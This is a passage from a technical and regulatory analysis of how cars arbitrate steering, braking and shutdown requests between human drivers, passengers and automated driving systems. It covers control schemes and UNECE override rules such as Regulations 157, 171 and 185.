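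Which set applies depends on whether the driver's arms are stiff enough to complete the manoeuvre. This is a questionable test of who should prevail, because it would give control to a panicking driver who swerves the wrong way with rigid arms and take it from a relaxed driver who has correctly picked the free side.

*Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) adds a minimum for the combined torque of the driver and the automation, for a safe manoeuvre. The higher this minimum is set, the more strongly the two oppose each other in steering.

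*Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles Using Self-Triggered Adaptive Dynamic* (2025) divides control according to whether the driver and the automation steer in the same direction. It multiplies the two steering inputs and adds up the product over a short period. If both steer the same way, the result is positive and the automation takes a larger share to relieve the driver. If they steer in opposite directions, the result is negative and the driver dominates, even when the driver is wrong. The product is zero whenever the driver isn't steering, so it can't distinguish a driver who is content to go straight from one who is asleep.

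Other schemes treat the conflict as a game in which each player has a preferred path and a penalty for leaving it. The review *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds. In a Nash game, both players act at once, and each tries to cancel the other's unwanted influence. In a Stackelberg game, one leads and the other responds. In a cooperative game, each takes the other's preferred path into account. The Nash version closely resembles the Nagoya crash, where the computer countered the pilot's inputs and the pilot pushed harder.

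*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model to transfer control gradually to the driver. It multiplies the driver's cost weights by a factor α and the automation's by 1 − α. As α rises from 0 to 1, the automation's penalty for leaving its own path shrinks, so it tends to apply less torque.

A motor can also cancel the driver's steering torque entirely. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches advanced driving skills through forces on the steering wheel. At its maximum assistance level, the motor adds a torque meant to be equal and opposite to the learner's, so that only the automation's torque turns the wheel. Only the limit on the motor's torque prevents full cancellation.

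Izadi and Ghasemi's results, like those of Izadi and colleagues, come from simulations in which the driver is also a program. Izadi and Ghasemi's simulated driver follows a fixed curve that takes five seconds to turn the wheel by 1 radian, far slower than an emergency swerve. The driver's stiffness is preset, the tyres exert no torque, and the automation has exact information about the driver's intent. Such a simulation can show that a control law settles instead of oscillating, that equal stiffnesses cancel out, and how changing a weight moves the wheel. It can't show whether a person would tense up, give in or steer the other way when the wheel resists, because the simulated driver doesn't react to the wheel. It also can't show whether the driver or the automation should prevail, because both have detected the obstacle and the automation's information about the road is always correct.

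### Blended commands and steer-by-wire

The software can also do the averaging directly. Wang and colleagues give the usual formula for weighted blending:

u = λ·u_H + (1 − λ)·u_A

where u_H is the human's command, u_A the automation's, and λ the human's share, between 0 and 1. If the driver turns the wheel 20° left, the automation calculates 5° left and λ is 0.6, the car steers 0.6 × 20° + 0.4 × 5° = 14° left.

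This is the spring formula with λ in place of K_H/(K_H + K_A), and it has the same deadlock. At λ = 0.5, equal and opposite swerves cancel out. But the driver can no longer gain authority by tensing their arms, because the software sets λ.

Wang and colleagues sort the rules for setting λ into three groups. Piecewise rules classify the situation as safe, borderline or dangerous. The driver steers alone when it is safe, the automation takes over when it is dangerous, and a preset mixture of the two applies when it is borderline. With λ at zero, such a rule amounts to hard protection. Exponential rules replace the steps with a smooth curve, based for instance on how distracted the driver appears. U-shaped rules give the most help to drivers who have very little or very much to do, because people drive worse when drowsy or overloaded.

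Blending of this kind suits steer-by-wire. According to *Robust H∞ Position Controller for Steering Systems* (2024), the angle of the steering wheel normally sets the target position for the steering rack. To mediate the driver's input, engineers only have to replace that angle with a blended one. The driver could then hold the steering wheel 30° to the left while the car went straight, which a rigid column would prevent.

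Decoupling lets the automation swerve without wrenching the wheel out of the driver's hands, and it prevents the driver's stiff arms from blocking a correct manoeuvre. However, the driver can no longer physically override the automation through the steering column, and may not feel when their steering conflicts with the automation's.

### A share that grows as the driver recovers

Lv and colleagues designed their two-phase interface for a driver who has been reading a phone and now has to take over. It limits the driver's share of the steering according to their attention and arm stiffness. A camera system estimates attention from posture, gaze and blinking. The car also estimates arm stiffness, and classifies anything above 2.5 N·m/rad as high.

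| Attention | Arm stiffness | Maximum share for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 30% |
| High | Low | 60% |
| Low | High | 60% |
| High | High | 90%, then 100% once the driver's share reaches 90% |

The share in this table is not λ, and it isn't a share of the steering angle. Lv and colleagues define it as a ratio of torques:

share = min(maximum share, T_H / T_ref)

T_H is the driver's torque, and T_ref is the torque the automation calculates is needed to keep the car in the centre of its lane. Suppose T_ref is 2 N·m and the driver, now attentive but with relaxed arms, applies 0.8 N·m. The ratio T_H/T_ref is 40%, and so is the share. If the driver applies 1.6 N·m, the ratio is 80%, but the limit reduces the share to 60%. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio becomes meaningless on a straight road, where T_ref is close to zero.

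While the driver's share of control is below 60%, a motor under the steering wheel guides the driver's hands towards the right movement. Above 60%, it only makes small corrections. Once the share has stayed at or above 90% for 1.5 seconds, the automation disengages. Until then, a second motor at the far end of the steering column steers the car, so that its torque acts on the wheels and not on the driver's hands.

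During the handover, the second motor's torque is T_ref − T_H − T_haptic, where T_H is the driver's torque and T_haptic is the guiding torque from the first motor. The three torques always add up to T_ref, whatever the driver does. If the driver applies 1 N·m in the same direction as T_ref, the motor supplies the rest. If the driver applies 1 N·m in the opposite direction, perhaps to avoid something in the lane, the motor adds 1 N·m more than it would if the driver did nothing. The driver's share therefore measures only how closely the driver agrees with the automation, and on paper a driver who wanted to go somewhere else could never earn control.

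This is a delayed override that suppresses input until the condition is met. It may suit the calm handovers that Lv and colleagues tested with 26 drivers on a closed track, but they did not test emergencies.

### Braking: the stronger demand wins

Braking is easier to arbitrate because there is no left or right, only more or less. A common-sense rule is to take the larger demand:

braking = max(driver's demand, automation's demand)

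One way to combine the two inputs is to apply the larger braking demand. If the automation demands 6 m/s² and the driver 4 m/s², the car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver demands 8 m/s², it brakes at 8 m/s². A patent application published on uspto.report covers a similar control device, which increases or maintains the braking request when the driver presses the brake pedal during automated braking.

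Averaging the driver's and the system's braking demands would be dangerous in an emergency stop. If the system demanded 6 m/s² and the driver's light press on the pedal demanded 4 m/s², an equally weighted average would reduce the braking to 5 m/s². Adding the two demands would give 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver and probably more than the driver wanted.

If the car applies the larger of the two braking demands, a driver who wants more braking overrides the automation immediately, but a driver who wants less is suppressed. This rule can't cause a deadlock or correct a false alarm. If the automation demands 6 m/s² of braking for a shadow, a driver who takes their foot off the brake pedal demands zero, and the car still brakes at 6 m/s². The driver has to use the accelerator to cancel the braking.

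### Negotiating a manoeuvre

The left-or-right deadlock arises because the arbitration scheme averages two steering angles regardless of the plans behind them. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues note that taking the middle could be fatal. They propose an interaction mediator, software with four modules that first settles which manoeuvre to perform and then combines the control inputs.

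1. The mode unit determines how driver and automation divide the work. Its three modes take their names from horse riding. With a tight rein, the driver steers with some assistance. With a loose rein, the automation steers and the driver directs it. With a secured rein, the automation drives and the driver may temporarily do something else. The driver can change mode with a button or by gripping the control more tightly or loosely.
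2. The manoeuvre unit lists the manoeuvres that are currently possible, such as following the lane or changing to the left lane, and scores the advantages and drawbacks of each.
3. The trajectory unit plans the path and lets the driver adjust details such as the speed or the position in the lane.
4. The coupling valve merges the remaining inputs into one command for the car. With a tight rein, for example, the automation might supply 30% of the necessary steering angle.

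In the earlier obstacle example, a mediator on a loose rein would have two manoeuvres to choose from, passing on the left and passing on the right, with a collision excluded. If the driver steers briefly to the left, the mediator interprets this as a request to pass on the left, and the automation carries out the full 30° swerve. The driver's input decides the outcome, even though the mediator has reinterpreted it. A display on the windscreen shows the chosen path so that the driver can correct a misunderstanding.

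Negotiation has its own weaknesses. The driver needs time to notice and correct a misinterpreted gesture, and a manoeuvre that the automation wrongly classifies as impossible is never offered. If the sensors falsely detect a car on the left, for example, the driver can't choose to go left through negotiation.

In Baltzer and colleagues' design, a driver who steers, brakes or accelerates hard enough in an emergency takes back much of the control. The mediator can also take control from the driver. If the car is heading for an obstacle and the driver does nothing to improve matters, the mediator starts with ticks and vibrations in the control device, adds a growing counterforce, and finally disconnects the driver and evades the obstacle or brakes by itself. Steering towards the automation's preferred path restores the connection. The difficult case is when a driver acts forcefully but the software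 doesn't classify the action as an improvement. In a simulator study, 20 people gave the mediator encouraging usability ratings, but Baltzer and colleagues still wanted experiments on the disconnection scheme.

### Shared or traded control

All these schemes use shared control, traded control or a combination of the two. In shared control, the human and the automation work on the same task at the same time, as with two springs on one wheel. In traded control, they take turns, as with the threshold switch. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate about which is better for cars. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground.

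Abbink argues for shared control because people who only supervise lose track of the road and of what the automation is doing. Their skills also fade, and they trust the system too much or too little. A driver who constantly feels the automation through the wheel stays involved and can correct it without switching it off. Abbink cites a simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while those who had let the automation steer reacted too late.

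De Winter replies that such failures rarely occur at such a moment, and that shared control offers little on an ordinary journey. In one study, it reduced the average distance from the lane centre only from 8.7 to 7.4 cm. Drivers in the same study drove faster with it, at 113 instead of 106 km/h, which could cancel out the benefit. The forces on the wheel may be too faint for drivers to tell whether the system is on, and if only the driver or only the system starts a lane change, the two steer against each other.

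Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues compared forms of automatic evasive steering in a simulator, including faulty automation that steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter uses their crash rates to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and dangerously in 1%. He estimates 10 collisions for automation that drivers couldn't interfere with, 55 for shared control with strong guidance, and 228 for shared control with weak guidance. According to de Winter, even automation that was right only 75% of the time would crash less often than shared control.

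However, the calculation begins with 1,000 real emergencies, so it leaves out every case in which the automation swerves when there is no emergency. In the lane-change example of the previous section, false alarms outnumbered real dangers by more than ten to one. An unnecessary swerve that the driver can't resist is also much worse than an unnecessary refusal to change lanes.

Abbink excludes automatic emergency braking and steering from the debate because they do what people can't. De Winter objects that this rules out the counterexamples by definition. The two are closer than they seem on continuous automation, since Abbink accepts traded control once it is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility. Until then, Abbink wants the responsible driver to stay involved in the steering, which fits the principle that nobody should have more responsibility than authority.

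Petermeijer accuses supporters of both shared control and taking turns of selecting convenient evidence. There is little proof that drivers whose hands are engaged are also paying attention to the road, and blaming most crashes on human error doesn't show that automation would have avoided them. Petermeijer argues that the choice depends on the complexity of the surroundings. On a motorway, the automation can usually signal early that the driver needs to take over, so taking turns works well. In moderately complex traffic, errors come without warning, and a driver who is already steering can correct them at once. In the most complex city traffic, even shared control may have to give way to manual driving.

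Petermeijer presents these boundaries as a hypothesis, and they shift as automation improves. In 2022, the example of traded control was a Mercedes-Benz system limited to motorways and 60 km/h, but UNECE's rules for such systems now allow 130 km/h. Few studies have compared the two schemes directly. George and colleagues did so with 24 drivers, but deliberately used simple versions of both.

A car could also combine haptic guidance for ordinary lane keeping with automatic evasive steering for emergencies. De Winter and colleagues say this needs further research on arbitration and the risk of injury. Injury is a concern because the driver would have both hands on the wheel when the motor suddenly turned it. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, drivers were often unwilling to let go.

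## Vehicle rules: when a driver's input must, may or need not take effect

Baltzer and colleagues' mediator could disconnect the driver from the steering, but only in a simulator. To sell such a car in Europe, a manufacturer needs type approval, a government certificate that the model meets the vehicle rules. UNECE's regulations therefore show which forms of override governments accept. They are weaker evidence of what is safe, because governments and industry negotiate them, often before many people have driven the cars.

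If a rule uses "shall" for an input that overrides the automation, the input has to take effect in every approved car. If it uses "may", each manufacturer decides, so two approved cars can respond differently to the same pedal movement.

### The Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that binds most European countries, takes precedence over the technical rules. Article 8 requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Many lawyers took this to rule out any system that could override the driver. The HAVEit team did its work before a 2016 amendment loosened the requirement.

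Under the amendment, paragraph 5bis, a system that influences driving complies if it either conforms to international technical regulations, such as UNECE's, or "can be overridden or switched off by the driver". A system that suppresses the driver's steering is therefore compatible with the treaty as long as a UN regulation permits the suppression. In practice, the committees that write the technical rules decide who has final authority.

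As worded, the second route also seems to allow a system that the driver can switch off before setting out but can't overpower while it is operating.

### Steering, braking and accelerating against automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has the most detailed override rules. Under UNECE's 2023 text, a driver's input must override the system when the driver steers beyond the threshold, brakes harder than the system, or holds the car at a standstill with the brakes. Pressing the accelerator may, but need not, override the system, and it must not cause the system to break any of its other requirements.

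For example, at 60 km/h the system has to stay at least 1.6 s, or 26.7 m, behind the car ahead. If a driver with both hands off the wheel presses the accelerator to close the gap to 15 m, the car may speed up a little and then stop gaining on the car ahead. In another approved car, pressing the pedal may have no effect.

Comparing expected losses, as in the theory section, would lead to the same ranking. Obeying a mistaken press of the brake usually does little harm, while blocking a correct one could be fatal. With the accelerator, obeying a mistaken press is usually more harmful than blocking a correct one.

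If the driver overrides the system with a pedal while holding the wheel, the system switches off and the driver takes over all of the driving. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, the pedal changes only the speed. The system keeps steering and immediately issues a transition demand, its request that the driver take over. Even a brake press too weak to override the system triggers this request, provided it is firm enough to rule out accidental contact. These rules prevent a pedal press from leaving the car with nobody steering. For the same reason, the manufacturer must put the off switch on the steering wheel or otherwise ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when the system switches off.

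Using the indicator also triggers a transition demand. The system treats the signal as a sign that the driver wants to drive, even if the driver only wanted the car to change lanes. This is a mild form of mediation because the system reinterprets the driver's input.

UNECE sets no figures for the steering threshold. The manufacturer chooses them and justifies to the testing body how they vary with the driver's attentiveness. A driver counts as attentive when the car confirms that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or moving their head mainly for driving. Someone who stares at the road while thinking about work would pass. In its regulation on driver assistance, UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems can't yet directly detect cognitive disengagement. The attentiveness check can therefore catch a driver who knocks the wheel while watching a film, but it can't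 determine whether a driver who swerves has thought about it or is confused.

Once the system has asked for a takeover, it switches off when the driver takes hold of the wheel and appears attentive, even if the driver doesn't steer against it. The request makes the driver's intention easier to infer, so a weaker signal is enough.

### When the system may delay or refuse

The system may delay its deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre, and UNECE counts any automatic braking demand above 5 m/s² as one.

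The delay applies to deactivation, not override. If the driver steers towards the hard shoulder instead of pressing the off switch, the steering must still take effect unless the system links it to a new collision risk. The car may keep braking while the driver steers, which divides the task much as Muslim and Itoh proposed.

The permission to suppress an input linked to an imminent collision goes further, because it takes precedence over the rules for all three controls. It covers even a driver's attempt to brake harder, so a system could arguably soften a needless emergency stop when a lorry is close behind.

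Both permissions depend on what counts as imminent, which for UNECE is a collision that braking below 5 m/s² can't avoid. For a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent at a distance of

d = v² / (2 × 5)

where v is the speed in metres per second. The last column of the table shows how much room the car would need if it braked at 8 m/s², the hard stop on a dry road from the first section.

| Speed | Risk becomes imminent at | Time to impact at constant speed | Stopping distance at 8 m/s² |
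|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 1.7 s | 17 m |
| 100 km/h | 77 m | 2.8 s | 48 m |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 3.6 s | 82 m |

At 130 km/h, a stationary vehicle more than a hundred metres ahead can count as an imminent risk, even though braking hard would still avoid a collision. The definition also considers only braking. A driver might pull into the next lane to avoid a ladder, see a broken-down van 120 m ahead, and plan to pull back in after passing the ladder. The driver has more than three seconds to do so, but the system may treat the swerve as the cause of an imminent collision and suppress it.

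Raising the speed limit from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h made such cases more likely. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it rose from 28 m to 130 m. GlobalAutoRegs records that Germany proposed the higher limit in September 2020. Switzerland called the increase counterproductive, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it. At the same meeting, carmakers asked for clarification of how an imminent collision is defined and of the rules on deactivating the system through the driving controls.

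The sensors add little margin. For a top speed of 130 km/h, UNECE requires them to have a range of at least 150 m. At that speed, a car that first detects a stationary obstacle 150 m away has about half a second before the risk becomes imminent.

The permission to suppress a driver's input also depends on what the system has detected, and the detection may be wrong. If the sensors mistakenly detect a car in the next lane, and the driver steers into that lane to escape a real danger, the system may still block the steering. UNECE addresses this indirectly. A single perception error should not create a hazard, and the manufacturer has to convince the testing body that its design prevents this. But the override clauses set no limit on how often the system may wrongly suppress the driver's input. In the theory section, that frequency largely determined whether blocking the driver did less harm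 than obeying.

These rules do not oblige a manufacturer to delay or suppress a driver's input, so two cars with the same approval could differ on who has final authority in an emergency, and a driver who changes cars may not know it. The manufacturer may also choose a different override strategy for severe failures of the system or the vehicle, which it must declare and the testing body must assess.

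### "At any time"

According to the introduction to Regulation 157, the driver can override the system "at any time". This conflicts with the clause on suppression and fits poorly with the manufacturer's freedom to ignore accelerator input. Approval depends on the numbered requirements, so a car that suppresses a driver's steering can pass. But a driver or court that relied on the introduction would misunderstand who has the final say.

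According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom asked in May 2026 to replace "override" with "deactivate", in a request attached to a carmakers' proposal on reporting critical incidents. The change would remove the conflict with suppression of the driver's input, because a driver whose steering has no effect may still be able to switch the system off. But it would create another conflict, because the system is allowed to delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. With either verb, "at any time" is inaccurate unless the sentence mentions the exception for imminent collisions.

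GlobalAutoRegs lists the British text among the proposals under formal review for a supplement to the regulation, but gives no outcome for the wording. GRVA, the working party responsible for automated vehicles, was due on 23 June to formally adopt the decisions from its May meeting. In September, GRVA sent a further supplement for a vote in March 2027, but GlobalAutoRegs describes its subjects as safety management and approvals that cover several countries.

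The clause will probably matter less for future designs. In June 2026 UNECE adopted a separate regulation for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185, which takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under a related amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 157 would not apply to a lane keeping system already approved under Regulation 185. An October 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would clarify in Regulation 185 that such a system must respond when a user asks to deactivate it.

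### What the data recorder must log

A car with automated lane keeping must carry a data recorder, and UNECE requires the recorder to log every reduction or suppression of driver input. It is hard to hold a manufacturer responsible for what happens while its software blocks the driver's input unless someone can show that the input was blocked.

Each entry need only contain the type of event, the reason where appropriate, the date, the time and the software version. The time need only be accurate to within one second either way, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m in one second. When several events share a time stamp, the recorder must at least preserve their order. It need not log how far the driver turned the wheel, how much of that input the system let through, or what the system classified as an obstacle. After a crash, investigators can read the entries from the preceding 30 seconds alongside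 the car's separate event data recorder. They have much less to examine if the system suppressed the driver's input but no crash followed.

Delayed deactivation leaves a larger gap in the record. The recorder has to log when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, and when the system switches off, but it doesn't have to log a request to switch off that the system has postponed. Suppose a driver presses the off switch during mistaken emergency braking and the system keeps braking for three more seconds. The log could show braking followed by a normal deactivation, with no sign that the driver had tried to switch the system off earlier.

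When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. GRVA has considered a capacity of 2,500 time stamps, which it expects to cover about six months of use. A related French proposal from May 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to give testers a signal showing when an intervention began, whenever a regulation calls for its timing to be checked. That would help at approval, but it would not add the driver's postponed request to the log.

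### Driver assistance: the driver keeps the final say

In driver assistance, the driver stays responsible, and the rules leave them more authority. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, requires that drivers be able to override steering assistance at any time by deliberate action. It also limits the override force for lane keeping functions to 50 N at the steering wheel rim, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

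On the 19 cm wheel from the previous section, the 50 N limit corresponds to a torque of 9.5 N·m. That is almost 50 times the threshold in George and colleagues' simulator, and more than ten times the average torque that Lv and colleagues' drivers used to take over in a gentle bend. The limit therefore allows a lane keeping function that yields to a nudge or one that requires a firm pull (soft protection), but not one that the driver can't overpower (hard protection).

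The driver's ability to override can also be a reason to relax other requirements. In May 2026 the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers asked GRVA to exempt a low-speed steering function for off-road driving from the rules on obstacle detection. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they offered in return to limit the function to about 5 km/h, require the driver to be in the seat with the belt fastened, and let the driver override or deactivate it at any time. This reasoning is sound at walking pace, where a person has time to notice an obstacle, but it would be much weaker at 100 km/h.

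UN Regulation 171 covers the more capable assistance systems that steer and control speed together. UNECE specifies that such a system assists "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". The regulation's definition of a driver override covers the transmission as well as the brakes, accelerator and steering, so shifting into neutral counts as an override. GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS* (2023) records that Norway proposed a definition of the term in October 2023, while the regulation was still a draft.

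The contrast with Regulation 157 follows Flemisch and colleagues' principle that nobody should have more responsibility than authority. A lane keeping system that performs the whole driving task may sometimes refuse the driver's input, but an assistance system should not limit the driver's ability to intervene, because the driver answers for everything the car does. UNECE also wants a common standard for how drivers operate and override assistance systems, so that people can switch safely between makes of car. It acknowledges that it can require manufacturers to supply instructions but can't guarantee that drivers will read or understand them.

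The 2026 amendments keep this principle but change what the driver has to do. Under the original Regulation 171, a system that starts a manoeuvre must be designed to aim to follow the traffic rules. If the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only assists and doesn't ensure that it is legal. The driver is responsible either way. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that UNECE adopted a new series of amendments to the regulation in June 2026. According to the European Transport Safety Council, these amendments let the car overtake without the driver's confirmation.

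Requiring confirmation let the driver veto a manoeuvre before it began. Without that requirement, the driver has to notice the manoeuvre, judge it and override it while it is under way. On Sheridan's scale, the change moves the car from acting only with the driver's approval towards acting unless the driver objects. The driver has the same legal right to intervene but less time to use it.

Hands-off driving shortens that time further, because the driver first has to reach for the wheel. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, GRVA's text for the new amendments would also let a system refrain from asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads. These roads have at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more and a barrier or other separation from oncoming traffic. They have no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level, but pedestrians and cyclists may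 use them. GRVA added a test with a cyclist travelling along the road. A cyclist whom the sensors miss is the kind of hazard for which UNECE relies on the driver, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel will take longer to steer away.

### Emergency braking: interruption by the driver

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works without any action by the driver, so the rules concentrate on how the driver can stop it. UN Regulation 152 requires that the driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking by any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. The manufacturer decides which actions count and gives the testing body a list. The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 also requires that drivers be able to override AEB and emergency lane keeping. Drivers can switch these systems off only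 through a sequence of actions, and the systems come back on the next time the car starts.

The right to interrupt emergency braking is of limited use to a driver in the first second. A 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require a warning of a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at least 0.8 s before emergency braking (a demand of at least 5 m/s²), or when braking begins if the danger appears too late for that. A driver who takes 1.5 s to respond to the warning can therefore cancel false braking only 0.7 s after it begins. By then the car has lost about 13 km/h, and a driver following too closely may already have hit it. For short interventions, preventing false alarms does more good than making the braking easier to cancel.

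The US standard for AEB, issued in 2024 as FMVSS No. 127, includes tests for false activation. The car drives over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars, and the system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to any braking the driver applies. A UNECE group revising Regulation 152 also has requirements to prevent false activation in its terms of reference, and has until September 2028 to propose new text.

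Drivers can also disable AEB without intending to, because in some cars switching off stability control also switches off AEB. A driver might switch off stability control to get out of deep snow and then drive home without AEB. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) summarises an amendment that would require two deliberate actions before AEB could be disabled this way.

### The accelerator as a sign of error

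UN Regulation 175 covers acceleration control for pedal error, in which the automation mediates the driver's input by resisting it. The function holds the car back when the driver appears to have pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, for example while pulling away with another car directly in front.

During emergency braking, Regulation 152 lets the manufacturer treat a hard press of the accelerator as proof that the driver has understood the situation, whereas Regulation 175 treats it as a likely mistake when the car is in front of an obstacle at very low speed. Both rules can be reasonable, because the driver is more likely to be wrong in the second case. Hardly anyone means to accelerate hard into a parked car, but a driver on a motorway may have a good reason to speed up. Blocking the acceleration also does little harm when the car is barely moving. The weakness is that a driver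 at speed who presses the accelerator instead of the brake can cancel the emergency braking.

### Anti-lock brakes: mediation without an override

Regulators have long accepted anti-lock brakes, which drivers usually cannot override. A British case shows the risk of a system mediating the driver's braking on a false assumption about the car. In January 2022 a tyre came off a passenger car, the anti-lock system activated and prevented effective braking, and the car hit a stationary lorry. The coroner concluded that the system had worked as intended, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The system used the fastest-turning wheel as its reference for the car's speed. The wheel without its tyre was smaller and probably turned faster than the others, which would have made the intact wheels appear to be locking.

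The United Kingdom responded by proposing to amend UN Regulation 13-H, on the braking of passenger cars. Manufacturers would have to show how the system behaves when other parts fail, including tyres and wheels. The proposal wouldn't let the driver override the anti-lock system. That is probably right, since drivers panicking on ice would use an override far more often than drivers who had lost a tyre.

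### China's pending standard

By June 2026, China had finished drafting a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and the text was awaiting approval (刘, 2026, *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*). According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standard will build on the global technical regulation that UNECE adopted that month, adding more detailed requirements for each level, along with user training to prevent misuse.

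The announcements don't say how the standard will treat a driver who steers or brakes against the system. The choice will affect few cars at first, because China issued its first conditional Level 3 permits in December 2025, for only two models. Level 2 assistance is far more common, and 刘 reports that 69% of new passenger cars had it in January and February 2026.

### The rules compared

The table lists the main inputs under the UN regulations. An input can appear more than once because its effect depends on what the car is doing at the time.

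| Driver's input | Rule | Form of override |
|---|---|---|
| Steering beyond the threshold, automated lane keeping | Regulation 157: must take effect | Immediate |
| Braking harder than the system | Regulation 157: must take effect | Immediate |
| Accelerator, automated lane keeping | Regulation 157: may take effect within the system's other requirements | Mediated, or none |
| Indicator, automated lane keeping | Regulation 157: must trigger a transition demand | Mediated (reinterpreted) |
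| Off switch during an emergency manoeuvre | Regulation 157: may take effect only once the risk has passed | Delayed deactivation |
| Any input that the system links to an imminent collision | Regulation 157: need not take effect | Mediated, up to suppression |
| Steering against lane keeping assistance | Regulation 79: must take effect, with no more than 50 N | Immediate |
| Brakes, accelerator, steering or transmission, combined assistance | Regulation 171: driver must remain able to intervene | Immediate |
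| Positive action during automatic emergency braking | Regulation 152: must be able to interrupt the braking | Immediate |
| Accelerator pressed in apparent error | Regulation 175: car resists the input | Mediated |
| Full braking when a wheel is about to lock | Regulation 13-H: anti-lock system may reduce the braking | Mediated |

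## Vehicles without a responsible driver: requests from passengers, remote staff and police

Every input in the table above comes from someone who is driving or may soon have to. In a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle, nobody aboard has to drive, even when something fails. The argument that responsible people need authority therefore doesn't apply to passengers, who may be asleep, drunk or too young to drive. But passengers and people outside the vehicle may have information that the automated driving system (ADS) lacks. A passenger can notice smoke in the cabin, the operator's staff may see over a data link that a lane is closed, and a police officer may need the vehicle to stop.

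### Disengagement at Level 3 and Level 4

SAE's taxonomy describes what each level of automation does when a person asks it to disengage.

| Level | Person's role while the system is engaged | Response to a request to disengage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Driver | Disengages immediately |
| 3 | Must be ready to take over | Disengages immediately |
| 4 and 5 | Passenger | May delay |

At Level 3 the person is the system's backup, and cannot serve as one if the system does not release the steering. The system may not detect some failures, such as a broken suspension component, so a person who feels the car lurch must be able to take over without waiting for a request.

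At Level 4 the ADS performs the fallback itself, so a short delay in handing over control matters less. An instant handover could also be dangerous, because the person requesting control may have just woken up. SAE gives the example of a tight curve, where the ADS may release control gradually as the person's steering shows that they are fully re-engaged. In another SAE example, the ADS may move the vehicle out of a high-speed convoy before handing over. If the gap to the vehicle ahead were 10 m at 100 km/h, a driver would have to match that vehicle's braking within 0.36 s to be sure of not hitting it.

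The curve example shares a weakness with Lv and colleagues' handover interface: someone who steers around an undetected obstacle may seem unready.

SAE's taxonomy imposes no requirements and sets no maximum delay. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. Vehicle rules can depart from the taxonomy. For example, UN Regulation 157 lets a Level 3 system postpone deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre.

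At Levels 4 and 5, SAE expects the ADS to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, when a user requests it. SAE mentions delay only for disengaging the ADS. A passenger who can't take over the driving should therefore still be able to end the journey.

### UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

WP.29, UNECE's forum for vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation 185 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also adopted a global technical regulation with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which supplies vehicle security software. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *Notice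 and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting the global regulation. A country that decides against adopting it must give its reasons in writing.

After the June vote, Regulation 185 must pass a six-month objection period before it can enter into force. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July and notified the contracting parties on 30 July, so they can object until the end of January 2027. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them object. A country can also let it pass but decline to apply it from the start.

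Both texts distinguish automated driving features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT, the ADS must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. One provision concerns whether the user is looking at "the driving task relevant area". Guidance proposed in April 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display in this area. Depending on the feature and the situation, looking at just one of these may be enough, so a glance at the speedometer could count even though it is weak evidence of readiness.

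The drafters also discussed when a vehicle may ignore its own controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a Chinese proposal from June 2025 to amend the draft's provision on suppression of controls, and a separate proposal on the state of the controls. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal summary written before the vote, cites disabling the manual controls while the ADS is active as an example of a safeguard against foreseeable misuse.

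In a robotaxi that still has a steering wheel, disabling the controls would prevent a drunk passenger from steering, but also a sober one who had seen a cyclist the sensors missed. The first case is probably more common, since passengers have no reason to watch the road. If the vehicle depended on a fallback user, however, disabling the controls would remove that backup.

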